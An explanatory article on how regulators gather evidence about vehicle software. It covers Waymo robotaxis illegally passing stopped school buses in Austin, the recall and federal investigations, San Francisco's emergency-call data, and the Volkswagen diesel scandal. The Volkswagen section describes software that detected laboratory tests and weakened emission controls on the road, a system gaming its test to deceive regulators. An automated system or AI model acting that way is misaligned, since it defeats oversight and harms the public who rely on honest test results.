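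School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school* reports that one incident led the school district to review its footage. A letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), reports that by 20 November the district had found 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 per week. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove past the bus. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports that some of the cars slowed or stopped before going on.

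The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating for just over eight hours a day, in the morning and afternoon, until it could guarantee its cars would obey the law. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would pause, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but would not suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

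### What did the recall change?

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to a conflict between staying stopped for school buses and keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released a software version that predicted other road users' behaviour differently. It sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way. The fix prioritises staying stopped over clearing the bus's path.

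Waymo installed the fix on all 3,067 affected driving systems between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall on 10 December. The filing did not change the cars further, but it put the cause and the dates on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check.

Waymo's own monitoring deserves some credit. It found what the company calls the first known event, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. (The Atlanta incident happened on the same date, but NHTSA wrote that the Atlanta car stopped, so they may be different events.) In October, engineers looking into a rise in such events found the cause. The district could not have found the cause from bus video, which doesn't show what the software calculated.

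Waymo's report lists 12 citations related to the fault, fewer than the 19 violations the district had counted. Some of the 19 may not have led to citations, and others may have had a different cause. Each side would need the other's records to explain the difference.

The district also complained that five violations came after Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. These violations don't necessarily show that the fix failed, because installation continued until 17 November and some of the cars may still have had the old software. The bus cameras couldn't show which version a car was running.

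### After the fix

Several violations happened after 17 November, and these are a better test. TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe* reports one on 1 December. The district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district again asked Waymo to stop operating on school-day mornings and afternoons.

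The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes a violation by a Waymo car in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, followed by the car behind it, and nobody was hit.

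The fault Waymo had described in its recall can't fully explain this, because a person gave the car a wrong answer. That answer could also mislead anyone relying on the car's log. A search for cars that passed buses with active signals would miss this one if it took the "No" as true, but the bus's cameras showed that the signals were active. The NTSB hasn't explained why the assistant answered "No". If the video was poor, Waymo may need a better connection, but if the assistant didn't know the Texas rule, they need training.

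The NTSB is also investigating a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the agency later added an incident from 25 March. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for any of them. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them (Education Week, 2026).

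NHTSA can investigate whether a recall worked by opening a "recall query". On 6 November 2026 it opened one covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully installed. The query could lead to another recall, but opening it doesn't mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

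NHTSA's count is hard to interpret because the total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Austin had 19 incidents before 20 November and only five more by mid-January. To find that most incidents came later, NHTSA must have counted incidents after mid-January or outside Austin, or left out some of Austin's early ones. Many of the incidents it counted may have come from Waymo's own answers to the agency.

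### Waymo's defence

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the Austin school bus incidents involved a collision and that the company is confident its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). Waymo also says its cars have about 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do.

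That figure is impressive, and injury crashes are fairly hard to hide. But the figure mostly reflects driving on ordinary streets and crossings. A fleet could be very good at avoiding pedestrians in general and still pass stopped school buses too often.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses often. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were ordinary cars. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that Austin recorded thousands of stop-arm violations during the school year and that human drivers committed the vast majority of them. To compare Waymo with those drivers, we would need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its vehicles had encountered one, but the answer doesn't seem to be public.

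In November 2026, Waymo said it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this claim. It is consistent with NHTSA's statement, because the incidents after the fix could all have happened by March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car that illegally passes a bus is unlikely to get a ticket if the bus has no cameras.

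### Counting blocked streets from emergency calls

San Francisco had even less evidence when robotaxis began to block its streets. It had no cameras dedicated to the problem, and California did not yet require companies to report immobilisations. The city relied on 9-1-1 calls, social media and news stories, which were also the state DMV's only sources.

In January 2023, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority used these calls to argue against letting Waymo operate commercially throughout the city. It warned that the calls probably represented only a fraction of the stops. Most of the reported stops happened late at night, when few people could see them, and many witnesses would not think to call an emergency number about a stationary car.

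The calls were also a poor guide to where the problem was worst. The California State Assembly quotes the city as saying that reports clustered downtown, on bus and bicycle routes, at junctions and on the streets with the most serious crashes. Robotaxis may have stopped there more often, but those streets also have more witnesses. Suppose cars block a downtown street and a quiet residential street ten times each. If people report half of the downtown stops and a tenth of those on the quiet street, the city gets five reports from downtown and one from the quiet street.

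A caller also could not always tell why a car had stopped. In 2023, activists immobilised some robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Someone who arrived after the cone fell off would have seen only a stopped car, as they would after a software failure.

Despite these weaknesses, the calls showed that the problem was real. The city could reasonably use them to ask for better data, but not to calculate a rate.

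### Diesel cars that passed in the laboratory

Regulators learned a similar lesson from diesel cars. For decades they had measured a new car's emissions mainly in a laboratory, where a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. In a 2014 study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road.

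The researchers tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They put a portable instrument in each car and connected it to the exhaust to measure nitrogen oxides, pollutants that can damage the lungs and contribute to smog. They drove the cars on five routes in California that included motorways, city streets and hills, and also drove the Passat to Seattle and back.

The US limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre. The Jetta averaged 0.61 to 1.5 grams per kilometre, depending on the route, which is roughly 15 to 35 times the limit. The Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The BMW was generally at or below the limit except on a hilly rural route, which showed that a diesel car could meet the limit on the road. Both Volkswagens met the limit when California's air regulator tested them in its laboratory.

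Volkswagen had written software that used signals such as steering, speed and air pressure to detect when a car was being tested. The software let the emission controls work fully during a test but reduced their effect on the road. The company eventually admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

The road tests showed that emissions were too high but did not directly reveal the deception, and Volkswagen at first offered technical explanations. In December 2014 it began recalling nearly 500,000 American cars for a software update that was supposed to solve the problem. California tested updated cars on the road in May 2015 and found that their emissions were still far too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception that September, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

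Volkswagen and Waymo each announced a software fix, but evidence from the road showed that the problem had continued. Volkswagen deliberately cheated, whereas there is no evidence that Waymo did.

### What Europe changed

The European Union was already developing a road test when the scandal broke. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass a drive of 90 to 120 minutes on city streets, rural roads and motorways, with portable instruments on board. At first, a diesel car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, or 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. The EU tightened this to 1.43 times for new types in 2020. The allowance was partly for measurement error, since portable instruments are less accurate than a laboratory, but the initial allowance was also a concession to carmakers that needed time to redesign their cars.

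The EU later added checks on cars already in use, which independent laboratories can also carry out, so a maker can no longer assume that only the car it has carefully prepared will be tested.

A road test still covers only a couple of hours of driving by a few cars. Euro 7, a 2024 EU regulation, therefore requires on-board monitoring, in which sensors in each car track its emissions as it ages. It set a start date of 29 November 2026 for new types of car. On-board monitoring covers far more driving than portable instruments can, but the carmaker chooses and installs the sensors. Inspectors can use a portable instrument to check whether the car's sensors are accurate.

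### What outside evidence misses

Bus cameras also leave gaps in the record. Education Week reported in January that Los Angeles schools had no documented traffic violations by Waymo cars around their buses, and that other districts did not respond. A district may have no documented violations because the cars committed none, because its buses lack cameras, or because nobody reviewed the footage. Austin started looking for violations only after an incident.

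A camera can also be wrong. Its clock may be slow, or its view may not show whether the stop arm came out before the car reached the bus or while the car was alongside it. If the car was already alongside, the driver may have had no chance to stop. The car's log of its speed and distance at each moment could resolve this.

| Question | Camera on the bus | Car's record |
|---|---|---|
| Was the stop arm out? | Usually clear | Clear on video, but the log depends on what the software recognised |
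| Which software was running? | Unknown | Recorded |
| Did a remote assistant help? | Unknown | Recorded |
| Why did the car go? | Unknown | Often possible to work out |
| How many buses did the car stop for? | Only those with cameras | Only those the software recognised |

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for most of what an investigator would need to match outside observations with the car's own record. For each incident, it requested the time, coordinates, software version and any request for remote help. It also requested video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to at least 30 seconds after, shown alongside the car's planned path and its predictions about other road users. The agency could use this to find out, for instance, whether the software had failed to detect the bus or had detected it and moved the car anyway.

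The letter also asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident. The answers could help estimate how many violations nobody found. Suppose that over the same weeks and on the same routes, bus cameras catch 20 passes and Waymo's software flags 45, with 15 on both lists. The software found 15 of the cameras' 20, or 75%. If it finds 75% of all passes, the true total is about 45 ÷ 0.75 = 60. The two lists together contain 50 different passes, so about ten are probably missing from both.

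This method, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the two lists are independent. If heavy rain makes passes harder to spot for both the bus cameras and the car's software, the estimate of 60 will be too low. Matching errors usually make the estimate too high. If a slow clock on one bus hides two of the 15 matches, the estimate rises to 69, so investigators need to check the clocks before comparing the lists.
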